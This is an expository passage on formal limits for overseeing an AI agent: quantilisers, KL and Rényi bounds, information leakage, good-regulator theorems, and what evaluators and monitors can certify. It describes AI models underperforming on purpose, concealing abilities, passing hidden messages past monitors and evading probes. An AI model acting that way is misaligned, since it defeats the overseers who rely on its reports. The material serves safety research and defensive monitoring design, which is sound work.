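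*Large Language Models in the Loop* concludes that formal guarantees weaken as a language model takes more direct control of the system. If the model only writes a controller's code beforehand, engineers can verify the code by ordinary methods, and all the classical guarantees can still hold. If the model adjusts a certified controller's settings while it runs, the controller can still provide the weaker form of stability mentioned earlier. If the model chooses the actions itself, as some robot models do, almost no guarantees remain except those provided by an external filter, which the survey considers indispensable.

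That weaker stability depends on a limit on the model's errors, which, according to the survey, nobody can yet establish in general. The model's confidence doesn't establish a limit, because the model may be confident and wrong. Exact methods for verifying neural networks don't scale to models of this size. Engineers can send each plan to an external checker and ask the model to correct whatever fails, but the model often runs out of attempts before it produces a valid plan.

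The shop's refund account avoids this problem because its margin doesn't depend on the model. The payment system can add up the promised refunds and reject any that would take the total over the balance, whatever the agent writes and even if someone has manipulated it. It has no similar calculation for checking whether a reply misleads a customer.

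## Can a numerical limit on a model's behaviour bound the harm it does?

Nobody can define every way the agent's replies might harm a customer, but two kinds of limit don't need such a definition. One caps how far the agent's behaviour departs from a reference the team already trusts, such as the behaviour of its experienced employees. The other caps how much information can leave the system.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

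Jessica Taylor proposed a method of the first kind, quantilisation, in a 2016 paper. Suppose the team can generate replies that experienced employees might write. A program scores 1,000 of them, keeps the ten best and sends one of those at random. A program that searched all possible replies for the highest score might find one that scores well only because of a flaw in the scoring.

A quantiliser that chooses from the best share q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. If harm has a probability of one in a million under the reference and q is 1%, then

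P(harm) ≤ 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. The bound allows for the worst case, in which every harmful action is among the best-scoring 1%, so nobody has to know which actions are harmful. At 1,000 replies a day, it still permits one harmful reply every ten days, compared with one every 1,000 days under the reference.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the institute where Taylor worked, warns that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes many decisions. Suppose a harmful outcome takes three unusual steps in a row, each of which an employee would take one time in 100. The employee would cause the harm once in a million attempts. A 1% quantiliser applied to each step separately could take all three every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes a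 form of independence between costs.

The guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilisation gives the best guarantee when the omitted effects can be arbitrarily harmful but have limited benefits. Without that limit, great benefits from some of the reference's actions could offset great harms from others, so its average would hide those harms.

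Carey tested quantilisers on three games with flawed scores. In all three, they did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximise the flawed score, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one. The guarantee applied only in a pinball game, where they did somewhat worse than imitation. They had learned from just 380 recorded games, so they only approximated the method in the proof.

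### The KL penalty

Developers of language models commonly use a different limit. In reinforcement learning, they train a model by rewarding its outputs, often with scores from a reward model that predicts human ratings. These scores are a proxy for what people want, and a model can learn to exploit their errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The model learns to maximise

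average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference),

where β sets the price of each nat of departure. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes that most practical implementations use this form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution,

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the reference's probability of output y and R(y) is its reward. Suppose a harmful reply has a reference probability of one in a million, and all other replies earn equal rewards. If the harmful reply earns 10β more than the others, its probability rises to about 2.2%. If it earns 20β more, its probability is 99.8%. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, points out that when the reference considers two outputs equally likely, only the proxy reward decides between them.

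A penalty with a fixed price therefore sets no general ceiling on harm, but a fixed budget does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a limit on the KL divergence limits how far the probability of reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the task properly, can rise above the reference's. The ceiling for our one-in-a-million event comes from spending the whole budget on it. With a budget of 1 nat, its probability p can rise until

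p ln(p/0.000001) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/0.999999] = 1.

At p = 0.095, the first term is about 1.09 and the second about −0.09, so the ceiling is about 9.5%. A reference that causes harm only once in a billion cases lowers this ceiling to 5.9%. With a budget of 10 nats, the probability of the one-in-a-million event can reach 76%.

The ceiling is high because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so a large increase in the probability of one rare output adds little to the divergence. The 1% quantiliser has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its reference and keeps the probability of the event below 1 in 10,000. Another model with the same divergence could cause the event 38% of the time.

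### Rewards with extreme errors

A model can have a small KL divergence from a reference model and earn a very high proxy reward without being more useful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value of an output plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed (extreme values are rare, but not exponentially rare), some models achieve any average proxy reward, however high, with almost no KL divergence, while being no more useful than the reference model.

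Suppose the reference model has a 1/t² chance of getting a reward above t. Its chance of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a million. A model that raises this chance to 1 in 100 increases its average reward by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.08 nats. The reference's chance of a reward above a million is one in a trillion. Raising that to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least about 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats, and nearly all of the model's outputs stay the same.

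If the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough raises the average true value to any chosen level. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the reward models overrated. A chat model that used the best example they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, while its KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats.

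These results make the worst case less likely for those reward models, but the errors probably aren't independent of the true value in practice. The theorem shows only that bad low-KL models exist, and training may not find them. Developers can prevent this particular failure by capping the reward, but the cap wouldn't change the 9.5% ceiling.

Training can also produce heavy tails when a model searches for inputs that fool its reward model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tested such an attack. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising as the model moved away from the reference, while a separate "gold" reward rose and then fell. Penalties based on the Rényi divergence reduced both the extreme proxy rewards and the later decline in the gold reward.

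The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order. At order 1 it equals the KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to large increases in probability. As the order goes to infinity, it depends only on the largest increase, which a quantiliser limits. The ceilings for the one-in-a-million event show how much the order matters.

| Limit of 1 nat on | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|
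| KL divergence | 9.5% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.13% |
| Rényi divergence of order 4 | 0.0066% |
| Logarithm of the largest increase | 0.00027% |

At the same budget, the higher orders also leave less room for useful changes.

### References that imitate people

The shop wants to limit how far the agent departs from its best employees, but it may have only a model trained to imitate them. Training keeps KL(employees ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator rarely gives a low probability to things employees do, but it may still do things that they never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this gap can be. If employees never insult customers, the imitator might still do so once in a million replies. An agent that copies this imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and infinity from the employees.

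The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the employees' behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. One explanation is that employees always serve customers well. Another is that they do so until the first order from Greenland, then do whatever earns the most reward. If no such order has ever arrived, both explanations fit the records equally well.

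If the second explanation takes 20 more bits to write down, the imitator must still give it about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent that waits for the Greenland order can then pursue reward indefinitely, using at most about 14 nats of its budget in total. More data rules out this explanation only if the data include an order from Greenland. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly, so a safe budget can also grow only extremely slowly.

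They tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023. An agent played a teacher chatting with a student, and was rewarded more when the student's replies sounded more positive. It had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, because after those the reference model was likely to stay silent too. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less reliably.

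With GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, the reference's conversations were preferred to the agent's in 85% of comparisons when the total limit was 10 nats, and in 89% when it was 20. Under the same total limit, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones, even though they averaged fewer nats per token. An overseer should therefore track the total, since even a low average of 0.04 nats per token adds up to about 10 nats over 256 tokens.

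The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and silence in a chat is much milder than the failures the theorem predicts. But the experiment does show that, within a modest KL budget, a model can switch to simple behaviour that its reference model would rarely begin but would readily continue.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible explanation. If three explanations give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. It assigns the leftover probability to asking a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the employees. No practical version exists yet, and the requests for help would add to the reviewers' workload.

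### Limiting where actions lead

KL penalties usually compare a model's action probabilities with those of a reference policy at each step, but small differences can add up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of an insulin controller whose proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

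They propose limiting changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often an agent visits each state and what it does there. They measure the change by the χ² divergence, the new policy's average ratio of new to old frequency, minus 1. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r across the situations the reference visits. If the agent raises the proxy by g standard deviations, the true reward changes by at least

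[g − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r

standard deviations. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the agent could do worse than the reference. The result requires the agent to avoid anything the reference never does, and it covers the average reward, which can improve even if rare disasters become more common.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in simulations. The figures are true rewards, in thousands for traffic and glucose, and numbers closer to zero are better.

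| Policy | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The limit on states and actions did best in all three, and the difference was largest for glucose, where small changes in dose accumulate. The table shows results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward in each case. A developer who couldn't measure the true reward wouldn't know which strength to choose, though the χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

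For a chatbot that writes a single answer, limiting actions is equivalent to limiting occupancy. In this setting, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of limit to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### How safe the reference has to be

All of these bounds depend on how the reference behaves. If it causes harm once in 200 cases, a 1% quantiliser could cause harm half the time. Confirming that the rate is at most one in a million would take about three million harmless cases, as with the earlier escalation rule. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers tasks for which no good reference exists. A tight limit then keeps the agent close to the reference's poor behaviour, and loosening it lets the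 agent exploit the proxy.

The reference's rate of harm also depends on the requests it receives. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* assumes that the new model and the reference face the same distribution of prompts. Suppose one customer in 100,000 sends a trick message that makes the reference cause harm one time in ten, which gives an overall rate of 1 in 1,000,000. If the trick spreads until 1% of customers use it, the reference's rate rises to 1 in 1,000, and the bound on a 1% quantiliser's rate of harm rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

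### Limiting what information can leave

The second kind of limit is useful if the shop's agent can read customer records and the team worries about leaks. The capacity of a channel is the greatest mutual information between its input and output, over all input distributions. Without noise, a channel with M distinguishable messages carries at most log₂ M bits per message. Noise reduces this. For example, randomly flipping 11% of yes-or-no messages lowers the capacity from 1 bit to half a bit per message.

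A typed interface accepts only messages of a fixed form. If the agent must choose one of 16 codes, such as "approve" or "ask for a photo", each message carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

According to the data-processing inequality, processing a message can't add information about its source. Suppose the agent reads a customer's record and writes a page of notes, and a separate program turns the notes into one of the 16 codes. The code can't reveal more about the record than the notes do, and it can't reveal more than 4 bits, even if an attacker controls the agent. But the program must work from the notes alone, because if it also reads the record, the code could reveal something the notes left out.

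*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies this to tool calls. An agent declares which permissions it needs, and the interface rejects any call that requires a permission the agent has not declared. With 15 permissions, a call has 16 possible outcomes including rejection, which again gives 4 bits.

This figure counts only which permission a call uses. Calls also carry arguments, such as a file name or the text of an email, and a field of 100 letters and spaces could add as many as 475 bits. To stay within 4 bits, the interface would have to restrict the arguments as well, so that only 16 complete calls were possible. Metere's 53 software tests check that the code works as designed, but they don't measure how much a determined agent could leak through it.

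The amount an agent can leak grows with the number of messages it sends. A random 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, so an agent limited to 4 bits per message could leak one over 14 messages. At 1,000 messages a day, it could leak 4,000 bits a day, or about 180 kilobytes a year. The team could instead limit the total number of bits and require a person's approval once the agent reaches that limit.

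The agent can also convey information through timing. If it can choose the second within each minute at which it sends a code, and the recipient can see the time, there are 16 × 60 = 960 possibilities, or 9.9 bits per message. Sending every code at a fixed time removes the 5.9 bits that timing adds. If the agent can still choose to send nothing, silence acts as a seventeenth code.

The number of bits doesn't determine the harm. One bit is enough to reveal whether a particular person is a customer, and a 4-bit code that approves a $900 refund can cost the shop $900. The team still has to consider what each code does, which is feasible because four bits allow only 16 codes.

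The calculation must also include every channel. If the agent sets refunds to the cent, an amount between $0 and $100 can carry another 13.3 bits. Error messages and the order of tool calls can carry information too. Metere acknowledges that plain messages to users fall outside the proof, because they require no permission. An agent with a 4-bit tool interface could therefore write a customer's whole address in an ordinary reply.

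## How much must an overseer be able to see?

A narrow channel limits the overseer as well as the agent. If the shop's team knows only whether the monitor flagged a refund, the team can't treat two flagged refunds differently, even if one is fraudulent and the other is fine. Control and information theorists have worked out some of what an overseer loses by lacking this information.

### Matching responses to disturbances

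Suppose an order can have any one of 1,024 equally likely faults, which amounts to 10 bits of uncertainty. The team has eight possible remedies, or 3 bits. Suppose also that, under any one remedy, different faults always lead to different outcomes. A particular outcome can then result from at most eight faults, one for each remedy. There must therefore be at least 1,024/8 = 128 outcomes, so at least 7 bits of variation remain however the team chooses its remedies.

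W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, called this the law of requisite variety. As *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it, with variety measured here as entropy,

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) − K,

where D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. K is the variation that the situation absorbs without any help, which is zero in this example. If each remedy gave the same outcome for 128 different faults, K would be 7 bits, and eight remedies could be enough.

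The response also has to depend on the disturbance. An employee who picks one of the eight remedies at random uses 3 bits of variety but removes none of the 10 bits of variation. With K at zero, the variation can fall by at most the mutual information between fault and response. A team that can distinguish only two groups of faults can therefore remove at most 1 bit, even if it has a thousand remedies.

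The law concerns variation in outcomes, not harm. Customers might find all 128 outcomes acceptable, and if there were only one outcome, it could be bad for everyone.

### How much a controller gains by looking

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related limit in 2000. If X is the state of a system and C the controller's action, a single step of feedback control can reduce the system's entropy by at most

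ΔH_open + I(X; C),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without looking at the system, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between state and action.

Suppose the shop has two queues, half of its orders are in the wrong one, and an employee can only move an order to the other queue. Moving every order would still leave half of them wrong, so ΔH_open is zero. A monitor that judges each order correctly 89% of the time provides half a bit of information per order. If the employee moves the orders it flags, 11% of all orders end up in the wrong queue. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.5, which is the largest reduction the bound allows.

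The first term matters when an overseer has a drastic option, such as switching the agent off. Switching it off makes its behaviour completely predictable and requires no information about what the agent was doing. The overseer does need information to correct the agent while still using it.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the information will be useful. The shop's flags carry about 0.05 bits about whether a decision is wrong. If the team reversed every flagged decision without reading it, it would correct 16 errors and create 49, so daily errors would rise from 20 to 53 and the entropy from 0.14 to 0.30 bits.

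The timing of information also matters. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, distinguish regulation by error from regulation by cause. A cow's brain regulates by error when it responds to cooled blood by making the body produce more heat. It regulates by cause when nerves in the skin sense cold air and trigger the same response before the blood cools. Regulation by error always leaves some variation, because it needs errors to respond to. The shop's charts of wrong answers support regulation by error. A feed of the carrier's delays could let the team correct the agent's information before any customer asks.

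### Does good control require a model?

People often take the title of Conant and Ashby's paper to mean that nobody can control a system well without a model of it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says the paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it shows this.

The theorem concerns a system in state S, a regulator that takes action R, and an outcome Z that S and R jointly determine. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the state, R = h(S).

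The proof starts from a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes. For example, the outcomes might have overall probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the regulator more often used the response that leads to the likelier outcome, the probabilities might become 70% and 30%, and the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. The original regulator was therefore not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must all lead to the same outcome, so it can always use the same response to that state.

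This assumes that the state probabilities stay fixed or change slowly, and that every optimal regulator produces the same distribution of outcomes. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complicated.

John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that this is a very weak sense of "model". A regulator that copied the state as its action would qualify. So would one that did the same thing in every state, if that was optimal. The proof also gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the state, which an overseer rarely has. The mathematician John Baez, quoted in a comment on Wentworth's post, got stuck on the theorem's original paper because it doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion.

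Wentworth first repairs the good regulator theorem for a regulator that sees only evidence about the state and maximises expected utility. The regulator's simplest best action depends only on the probabilities of the possible states given that evidence. If two different logs both imply a 30% chance that the agent is faulty, an oversight team can respond to both in the same way. Wentworth was unsure whether this also held for minimising entropy, but *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for that goal when the regulator has imperfect knowledge.

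These repairs describe what a regulator does but not how it works inside. Wentworth's main result gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose an employee reads the shop's logs overnight and leaves a note for the morning team, which then learns how serious errors would be that day. Monday's logs imply a 10% chance of a fault and Tuesday's a 30% chance. If the team always switches the agent off when the chance exceeds 5%, the employee can write "switch it off" on both days. If the threshold might be 20%, the two notes have to differ. If any threshold is possible, the shortest adequate note has to convey the probability itself.

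The result therefore assumes that decisions are optimal, that information arrives in stages, that as little as possible must be stored, and that any difference between the stored probabilities could affect the decision once later information arrives. An overseer who only has to do reasonably well may not need a model.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point to many artificial systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a different theorem, that if an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment. This doesn't show that the agent stores anything like a map. The shop's payment system can likewise prevent overdrafts without a model of how the agent decides.

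### When outputs reveal the internal state

For other purposes, such as predicting when the agent will fail, the team may want to know the agent's internal state. A system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to determine its internal state.

The state of a car moving at constant speed consists of its position and speed. Two position readings a second apart reveal both, but speed readings alone never reveal the position. For a linear system whose state x has n variables and changes by x(t+1) = Ax(t), and whose output is Cx(t), engineers check whether the outputs determine the state by stacking the matrices C, CA, ..., CAⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable if the stack has rank n. For the car, position readings give the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have rank 2, while speed readings give (0, 1) twice, which has rank 1.

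*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of observability to language models. An ordinary text model carries nothing forward except the text in its context window, so anyone who can see all of that text knows the model's state. The model is therefore observable, though a user would also need its weights to calculate its activations from the text, and might not understand the activations.

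This changes when the provider adds memory that the user can't see. Liu and colleagues tested four kinds: a fixed token, a fixed list of numbers that matches no token, a record of the most probable tokens at the previous step, and a running average of such records. They varied the memory's contents and looked for the largest group of internal histories that produced identical text, in outputs of up to 100 tokens.

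| Hidden memory | Largest indistinguishable group, GPT-2 | Largest indistinguishable group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| Fixed numbers matching no token | 70% | 15% |
| Most probable tokens at the previous step | 80% | 30% |

The running average also left different histories indistinguishable. The user's prompt strongly affected how much could be distinguished. In a test on GPT-2 with 1,000 possible hidden tokens, a prompt optimised to expose differences cut the largest group of tokens that produced the same text to about 1% of the total, which still left roughly ten that could not be told apart.

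Two runs of a model can produce identical text at first and different text later. Researchers made a hidden prompt for LLaMA-2-7B that left the opening of its answer unchanged but then caused it to tell the user to visit a link. Finding such prompts took less than ten minutes on consumer graphics cards.

The percentages come from two old models that always chose the most probable next token, and they can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The underlying problem still affects any customer who rents a model with hidden instructions.

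Later experiments have studied models that hide an ability on purpose. In one, discussed in Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) told models to underperform on tests while another model monitored their reasoning and answers. The monitor caught most of the attempts that lowered the score, but it missed 16% to 36% of them when the models were told about it, compared with 2% to 6% when they weren't.

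### What an evaluator can certify

Mahran's paper, a single-author preprint from October 2026, asks what a test could establish if concealment were perfect. It starts from three premises.

- Every agent, including the evaluator, sorts inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart. Mahran calls this sorting the agent's partition.
- An agent's reply depends only on which group the input falls into. The same input always gets the same reply, and the agent carries no memory from one test to the next.
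- An agent can produce any pattern of replies that respects its groups. The theory doesn't ask how hard that pattern would be to compute.

Mahran illustrates the consequences with 20 worked solutions. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into ten pairs. In Mahran's "echo test", the evaluator sends a solution and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from what it sent.

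One model reads both the reasoning and the answer, and another reads only the answer. Both can give the same reply to every solution that has valid reasoning and the correct final answer, so the evaluator can't use those solutions to tell which model reads the reasoning. A third model misreads 8 as 3, so it must give the same reply to an answer of 8 as to an answer of 3, and at least one of those replies is wrong.

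If the evaluator tries every input, a pass proves that a model draws at least the distinctions the evaluator draws, but it sets no upper limit on what else the model can distinguish. Mahran also proves that no other test this evaluator can grade would certify more about the model's distinctions. If the team treated failure as evidence of concealment, it would accuse the model that misreads 8 and clear a model that was hiding its ability to read the reasoning.

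The result about imitation is stronger. If a model draws every distinction between inputs that a weaker model draws, it can copy the weaker model's reply to every input. No evaluator that sees only behaviour, however expert, can then tell the two apart. Harder questions don't help, because the copy answers them as the weaker model would. In the earlier detection bound, the KL divergence between the two models' replies is zero. Mahran concludes that behaviour alone can't show that a model lacks an ability unless we assume that the model cooperates.

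This follows almost directly from the definitions, because identical behaviour provides identical evidence. How much it matters depends on how closely real models satisfy the premises.

### Where the premises are weakest

The output of deployed language models is usually partly random. Mahran treats the random seed as part of the input, but an evaluator often can't hold the seed fixed. A model that confuses two inputs might then pass by luck. If its reply suits the first input with probability p, its reply suits the second with probability at most 1 − p. Its chance of passing both is therefore at most p(1 − p), and so at most 1/4. If the evaluator tries each input five times and the replies are independent, the chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 1,024.

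Randomness also makes exact imitation harder, because the imitator has to match how often the weaker model gives each answer. Suppose the weaker model is right 30% of the time on a kind of question and the imitator is right 40% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.023 nats per answer, so a CUSUM chart with a threshold of ln 10,000 would detect the difference after roughly 410 answers. But the evaluator has to know what the honest rate should be, or it can't tell a bad imitation of one weak model from a different weak model.

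In the experiments so far, imitation has been imperfect. Mahran cites Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) found that prompting alone was enough on multiple-choice questions. However, the same tests would not have detected a model that concealed its abilities well enough.

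The premise about memory excludes many agents, including one that remembers how the team tested it last week. The lower limit on a model's abilities is also less informative than it sounds, because a language model that can copy its prompt passes the echo test perfectly even if it understands none of the text. Mahran acknowledges that the theory measures which inputs a system can tell apart and that a skill requires more. An evaluator also can't try every input, and the theory doesn't specify how many they would need to try to find a pair that a model confuses.

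So the shop can't use the theory to estimate how likely its agent is to be hiding something, but the theory can help it choose a remedy. If an evaluator can't see the difference between two answers, asking the model harder questions won't fix that, while giving the evaluator more to look at might. Mahran predicts this pattern for concealment that survives extra questioning, but hasn't tested it.

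### When another source of evidence helps

According to the theory, an additional monitor adds information only if it distinguishes at least two cases that the existing monitors cannot. In the example of the 20 solutions, if one monitor already reads the final answer, a second that reports whether that answer is even adds nothing. Adding a monitor that reads only the reasoning instead raises the number of distinguishable groups from 10 to 20.

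This rule doesn't cover random error. If a judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, taking the majority of three verdicts cuts the error rate to 10.4%, even though the judge can't distinguish any more cases than before. Adding votes doesn't help if the judge is wrong because it never reads the reasoning.

A new source is especially valuable if the agent can't influence it. Suppose the shop's agent writes a note on each refund, and the warehouse scans every returned parcel. The scan records will contradict a false note that a parcel came back, but not a false note that the item was damaged, because a scan looks the same whether or not the item is damaged. Mahran proves that, in general, the agent can make the team mistake one situation for another exactly when every source outside its control looks the same in both, even if the source it controls looks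 different.

The shop could therefore have warehouse staff photograph returned items. Asking the agent for a second, more detailed note wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent would write that note too. As evidence, a model's written reasoning has the same weakness, because the model produces both the reasoning and the answer.

The proof assumes that someone compares the sources and rejects any combination that couldn't occur together, and that the agent's false entry leaves the other sources unchanged. The scan records give no protection if an employee reads the note without opening them, or if the shop lets the agent edit them.

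The same reasoning applies to hidden messages. If a monitor gives a reply the same score whether it ends "Kind regards" or "Best wishes", the agent can send one bit per reply through its choice of closing, and no analysis of the scores will reveal it. A second monitor that counts the closing phrases might notice a change in their frequencies. Mahran shows that a substitution is invisible for every possible mix of replies only if it never changes what the monitor reads from any single reply. This result covers monitors that judge replies one at a time, so a pattern across many replies could still reveal the message.

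### What access to activations adds

A probe, a small program that reads an agent's activations, can detect differences that don't appear in the text. Suppose the agent writes "refund approved" both when it has read that a parcel came back and when it has read that the parcel didn't. Two of its activations are (0.2, 0.9) in the first case and (0.2, −0.9) in the second. A probe can tell the cases apart only if it uses the second number, because the first is the same in both.

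A positive result therefore shows that the model represents a distinction. A negative result could mean that the model doesn't represent it or that the probe missed it. A negative result would rule out the distinction only if the probe preserved everything in the activations it reads, and even then only for those activations. Mahran also counts activations as an independent source only to the extent that the model can't shape them. Training a model against a probe may teach it to represent the same thing in a form the probe doesn't detect.

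An overseer with access to the weights can also change the model and see what happens. In experiments that Mahran describes, Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights. The noise made models that were doing their best worse in a predictable way, but it sometimes improved models that were underperforming on purpose. When models were instructed to underperform, the noise raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test.

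There is less evidence for models without such an instruction. Mistral Large came across a developer's note that gave it an incentive to underperform, and it scored 66.6% on 30 school mathematics problems. Two versions of it with added noise scored 100%. Tice and colleagues think the noise probably disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the underlying skill. On a harder task, the skill might fail first, and the test would not reveal the underperformance.

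These results don't contradict the proof about exact imitation, because a model with noisy weights is a different model and need not behave like the original. But the shop rents its model and can't read its activations or alter its weights, so it would have to rely on the AI company to run such tests and report them honestly. The warehouse scans also provide evidence that activations can't, because they show whether a parcel came back. Even a perfect probe would show only what the agent believed about the parcel, and the agent may have been misled by a customer who never returned it.

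## How are these methods used by regulators, hospitals and AI companies?

The law can require AI companies to monitor their systems, so that customers such as the shop don't depend entirely on a supplier's goodwill. How much this protects customers depends on whether the law also specifies how quickly or reliably a monitor must work.

### What official documents require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring and medicine, to monitor them after they go on sale, according to the European Commission's *Article 72*. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The purpose, as defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, is to identify any need for immediate corrective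 or preventive action.

These provisions don't specify a statistical test, a permitted false alarm rate or a time limit for noticing a problem. Suppose two companies sell hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, and both models start missing twice as many cases. One company's monitor raises an alarm after a week and the other's after a year. Both companies collect and analyse data systematically, so an inspector who objected to the slower monitor would have to argue that it isn't proportionate to the risk.

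In the version of the EU AI Act adopted in 2024, Article 73 gives the provider of a high-risk system at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. But the time runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a company that takes a year to notice one can still report it on time.

Nobody yet knows how strictly inspectors will interpret these provisions. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amended the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

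In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked hospitals and manufacturers for advice on measuring how AI-enabled devices perform in use. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) quotes the agency's interest in ways to manage "performance drift", such as detecting changes in a device's inputs and outputs. In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists further topics, including what should trigger an alarm and how to respond.

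Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected similar questions for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Their report sets no duties, though it notes that a White House memorandum, M-25-21, contains continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories:

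- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure against attacks and misuse
- whether it complies with laws and policies
- its large-scale effects on people.

The report lists baselines and alarm thresholds as gaps, drift detection as a barrier, and how often to monitor as an open question. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others didn't know what to do after a monitor found an anomaly.

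Participants also doubted that user feedback could make up for missing labels, because people often ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose a system fails 5% of its users, and 20% of those users answer a survey, compared with 2% of everyone else. About 34% of the answers will report a failure. A control chart of the answers could still detect a change in the failure rate, but only if the two response rates stayed the same.

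A single threshold written into law wouldn't suit every use of AI. Rao and colleagues found that monitoring depends heavily on the use, and the best threshold depends on the base rate and the harm each kind of error causes. A system that looks for tumours shouldn't have the same limit as one that writes product descriptions. A regulator could still require each company to state what change its monitor is designed to detect, how long detection takes and how often false alarms occur, though none of these documents does so.

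### What practitioners monitor

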